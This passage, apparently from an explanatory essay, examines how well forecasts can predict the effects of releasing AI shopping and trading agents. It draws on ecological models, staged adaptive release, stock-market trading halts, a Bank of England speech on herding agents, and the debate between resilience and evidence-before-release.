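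The disagreement about employment may be smaller than it looks. If a tenth of an occupation's workers are aged 22 to 25, a 16% fall in their employment reduces the occupation's total by only 1.6%, which a comparison of whole occupations could easily miss. The disagreement about wages is harder to reconcile. The two studies measure exposure differently and cover different workers, so one could support a forecast of falling wages while the other contradicts it. Naming the data source in the forecast would prevent that.

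All of these data also predate the release of Muse and Dots in September 2026. They cover chatbots, coding tools and earlier agents. Forecasts about personal agents that shop and negotiate cannot yet be compared with outcomes.

### What the record supports

| Outcome | How far ahead | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Total output after a known, sudden shock | About a quarter | One accurate forecast, made beforehand |
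| Output of single industries after the same shock | About a quarter | Errors of about 14 points on average |
| Direction of change for single groups | Years, once settled | Mostly right in one lake, in a model run afterwards |
| Reversals of a direct effect | Years, once settled | Two predicted in the same lake, both wrong |
| Jobs lost to AI | One to five years | Too few dated forecasts have come due |

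Past forecasts were most accurate for totals over short periods, which agrees with the evidence that professional growth forecasts are informative for about two quarters. They were least accurate for reversals, where a network calculation would be most valuable. Two failed predictions of reversals are too few to show that such predictions never work, but the record includes no successful ones.

The published record probably also makes the methods look more accurate than they are. When Pichler and colleagues released their forecast, they listed six other network models of the pandemic, covering other countries, that had appeared since the end of March. If each of the seven teams independently had a 10% chance of coming within a point of the outcome by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 52%, and that team would be the most likely to write about its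 forecast afterwards. Ecologists likewise have little reason to publish a food-web model that got the direction of half its predicted changes wrong.

For AI and jobs, selection may bias the record in the other direction. Newspapers often repeat the prediction that half of entry-level jobs will disappear, but rarely the prediction that little will change soon. A list of famous forecasts could therefore make forecasters look less accurate than they are.

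Olsson and colleagues analysed a fuller record of lake forecasts, which includes the 19 water-temperature models that failed to beat the seasonal average as well as the 10 that succeeded. If the record had included only the successes, forecasting lake temperatures would have looked easy.

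## Deciding what to do beyond the reach of the forecast

Companies and regulators have to decide about a release even when nobody can reliably forecast its net effects. An uncertain forecast can still help, because to choose between two options they only need to know which is better.

### Ranking options with an uncertain forecast

Suppose a company could release either of two agents in the region with the freelancers and client firms. Both agents help firms equally (+0.6), but the second passes some jobs on to freelancers, so its direct effect on them is −0.3 instead of −0.4. The forecaster knows only that *a*, the effect of firms' growth on freelance work, is between 0.25 and 1.

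Either agent could help or harm freelancers. The net effect ranges from −0.26 to +0.25 for the first agent and from −0.16 to +0.38 for the second. But at any value of *a*, the second agent is better for freelancers by at least 0.1, because an error in *a* shifts both forecasts in the same direction.

This does not settle whether to release an agent at all. For that, the decision-maker has to weigh the odds against the stakes. If a predicted gain turns out to be real with probability *p*, a release is worthwhile on average when

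loss if wrong / gain if right < *p* / (1 − *p*).

A forecast that is right 70% of the time justifies a release if the possible loss is less than 2.3 times the possible gain. If the loss would be ten times the gain, the forecast has to be right 91% of the time.

### How good a model has to be

In *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020) tested whether imprecise models can guide decisions. They simulated 1,000 food webs of two to nine species, took error-prone measurements of each web over 20 years, and fitted models to those measurements. They then used the models to predict whether, after ten years, eradicating a predator would leave each remaining species more or less abundant than doing nothing would.

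The predicted population sizes were often very uncertain. Adams and colleagues had expected the difference between eradicating the predator and doing nothing to be easier to predict, but it was about as uncertain. The models still predicted the direction of the difference correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even with measurements taken only every four years and a typical error of 40%. When the models included links that did not exist, accuracy fell but stayed above 65%.

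Adams and colleagues conclude that managers can use models that are not yet precise. But their test was close to a best case, because the simulated populations followed the same equations as the fitted models, without random disturbances.

In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) used 19 days of counts from 110 real laboratory microcosms, each with three to five species of single-celled animals. For each microcosm, they found 500 versions of a model that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated a sustained disturbance to one species. In 91% of cases, fewer than 85% of the versions agreed on the direction of the effect. The models also forecast the final day's counts no better than a forecast of "no change".

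Both studies can be right. If 70% of the versions predict an increase and 30% a decrease, the prediction is unclear by Botelho and colleagues' standard but could still be right more often than a guess. They measured only whether the versions agreed, because nobody carried out the presses on the real microcosms. But an economy is more like the microcosms than the simulations, because nobody knows the equations it follows. A forecast about agents based on similarly poor data would therefore probably be right less than 70% of the time.

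The microcosms also show a weakness in redrawing the interaction matrix around a single best estimate. The 500 versions often differed in whether two species competed, helped each other or were predator and prey, so a very different matrix can fit the same data. A forecaster should look for several matrices that fit and redraw the values around each one.

Choosing the most accurate model is not always safe either. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) uses examples from fisheries to show that the model with the best forecasts can lead to worse decisions, while the manager becomes increasingly confident in it. *The Forecast Trap* recommends considering a broader set of models.

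### Adaptive management

Ecologists use the term "adaptive management" for making decisions in stages and changing course as evidence comes in. For a shopping agent, it could work as follows:

1. **Choose a reversible release.** The company gives the agent to 5% of residents in ten towns, and shops keep their existing ways of taking orders.
2. **Name the signals to watch.** These should include people who don't use the agent, for example through the sales of shops it rarely chooses.
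3. **Fix the level that triggers a halt.** The company also names who will order the halt. It does both before the release, while it has less money at stake.
4. **Learn and adjust.** The forecaster compares the results with the predictions of several models, and the company then expands, changes or withdraws the agent.

The halt level must balance false alarms against delay. Suppose the weekly sales of these shops, compared with similar towns, normally vary by about 2 percentage points. If the company halts the release whenever sales are more than 4 points below normal, chance alone will cause about one halt a year. Requiring two such weeks in a row makes false alarms very rare, as long as one bad week does not make another more likely. But if the agent does reduce sales by 4 points, the average wait for a halt rises from two weeks to six.

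Adaptive management fails when harm grows faster than anyone can respond. If harm doubles every two weeks and takes six weeks to confirm and stop, it grows eightfold before it is stopped. To keep the loss below 8 points, the company would have to halt the release when the loss reached 1 point, but ordinary variation would cross that level in about three weeks out of ten.

It also fails when the harm is hidden at first, as the slow rise in margins at German petrol stations was. A company watching a small release there for three months would have seen nothing wrong. Early signals can also wrongly suggest lasting harm. For example, a strict halt level could end a release during an early dip in freelance work, before the eventual gain appeared.

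The third failure is irreversible harm, as with the *Mysis* shrimp. Withdrawing the agents would not restore skills that people had lost in the meantime. A small first stage limits such losses, though it can't rule them out in later stages.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges can respond to sudden harm without forecasting its cause. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The rule is the same whether the cause is a war, a pandemic or faulty software.

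The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Time of halt | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30, one second after opening | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Prices might have fallen further without the halts, so this doesn't show that they failed. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members came from the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from trading firms.

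Other research on the same four halts is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that share prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but buyers returned, especially for the shares that had fallen most. Traders may also rush to sell before a halt and so help trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* found that in March 2020 traders instead held back just before the halts.

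The magnet effect may depend on the design of the rule. China introduced a rule for halting trading across the whole market in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it had closed the market early twice.

The best evidence of cause and effect concerns trading pauses in single shares. On the Tokyo exchange, the price change that triggers a pause is a fixed number of yen. A 30-yen limit, for example, is 3% of a 1,000-yen share but 2% of a 1,500-yen share, so the second share pauses after a smaller percentage change for reasons unrelated to the news. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) used such differences to compare 500 large companies' shares from 2014 to 2021. Pauses made prices less volatile afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices.

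They report that an earlier study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath found higher volatility after pauses. That study compared periods before and after a rule change, so other market changes could have affected its result.

Trading pauses in Tokyo worked because traders could still place orders during them, and some offered to buy shares that had fallen or sell shares that had risen. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had been falling, particularly when the whole market was down. This is a serious limitation if agents act alike, because a pause may attract few buyers when most traders rely on agents that are all trying to sell.

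Each company could stop purchases by its own shopping agents, although no exchange could stop purchases by all of them. For example, a company could suspend purchases when customers dispute three times as many payments as usual. It would have to decide beforehand which purchases to exempt, since some users may rely on an agent to reorder medicine.

### Breeden on agents that react in unison

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility of similar safeguards for trading agents at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their goals drift. The danger is mostly in the future because trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

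The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding. Breeden said this work could also explore three questions:

- Are markets that use AI agents resilient enough?
- Could the agents' goals include public policy objectives?
- Do markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a crash?

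Breeden raised these measures as questions to investigate and did not commit the Bank to any of them. In the speech, Breeden said that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed", because the existing rules were written without autonomous agents in mind and people can't realistically approve every action. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, put this more strongly, writing that the Bank had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation.

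Giving agents public policy objectives or adopting Kohli's more varied risk rules could prevent some sell-offs, whereas a market-wide halt comes only after prices have crashed. But an agent that holds back from selling in a crash may lose money to one that doesn't. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare this to a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten return with a catch, so fewer may turn back next time. A public objective would therefore probably have to apply to all the main trading firms.

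Breeden also asked how banks would keep working if many failed at once, for instance after a cyberattack. One bank could take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do since 2022. Such backups would help no matter what caused the failure.

### Resilience or evidence before release

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and must become central to managing them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on making them safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

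*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a more detailed case for resilience over restrictions on model releases. Restrictions depend on a single chokepoint, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Enforcing restrictions would mean licensing models and giving governments growing control over what people may build and publish. Resilience works regardless of where a harm comes from. When worms spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, engineers responded with better software, faster patching and rewards for finding flaws, and people kept their access to computers.

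Tests before release can also miss what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such tests would also miss indirect effects that appear only after wide adoption.

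The main reason to demand evidence first is that nobody can foresee or undo some harms. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the writer Derek Thompson argues that AI has emergent risks unknown even to its developers, which could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. One could add that people who lose out economically may never have used an agent or agreed to its release, and that the company that profits has the best data on what its agents do.

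Supporters of evidence first can also reply that much of the resilience does not exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and say that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Releasing agents now and promising to build resilience later leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions may gain only a few months, which would help little unless governments used them to build defences. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, since the demands could grow with each new model. But they accept that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

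Their essay is mainly about misuse, such as cyberattacks, and two of its arguments are weaker for agents that shop or negotiate. These agents need access to shops and payment systems, which can refuse them, as Resy did. A restriction would also fall on the company whose product causes the effect, rather than on a toolmaker whose customers misuse its tool.

Nobody can prove before release that the agents' net effect will be harmless. It is more reasonable for a regulator to require tests of direct effects before the first stage of release, and measured results from each stage before the next. The case for waiting is strongest when the possible harm is irreversible, because neither a halt nor resilience can fully repair it.

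### Matching the release to the forecast

In the table, a direction is firm if it holds across very different models that fit the data, and uncertain if it differs between those models. Links are unknown if nobody can list the main groups the agents will affect.

| State of the forecast | If people can undo the harm | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Direction firm | Expand in stages if the effect is good; redesign the agent if it is bad | Start small and expand only after measuring the slowest important effects |
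| Direction uncertain | Choose the version that ranks best, release it to a few users and fix the halt level first | Wait, and measure the links that could reverse the direction |
| Links unknown | Run a small, capped trial to find the links, with halts based on outcomes and backups ready | Do not release; use simulations and evidence from similar changes to find the links |
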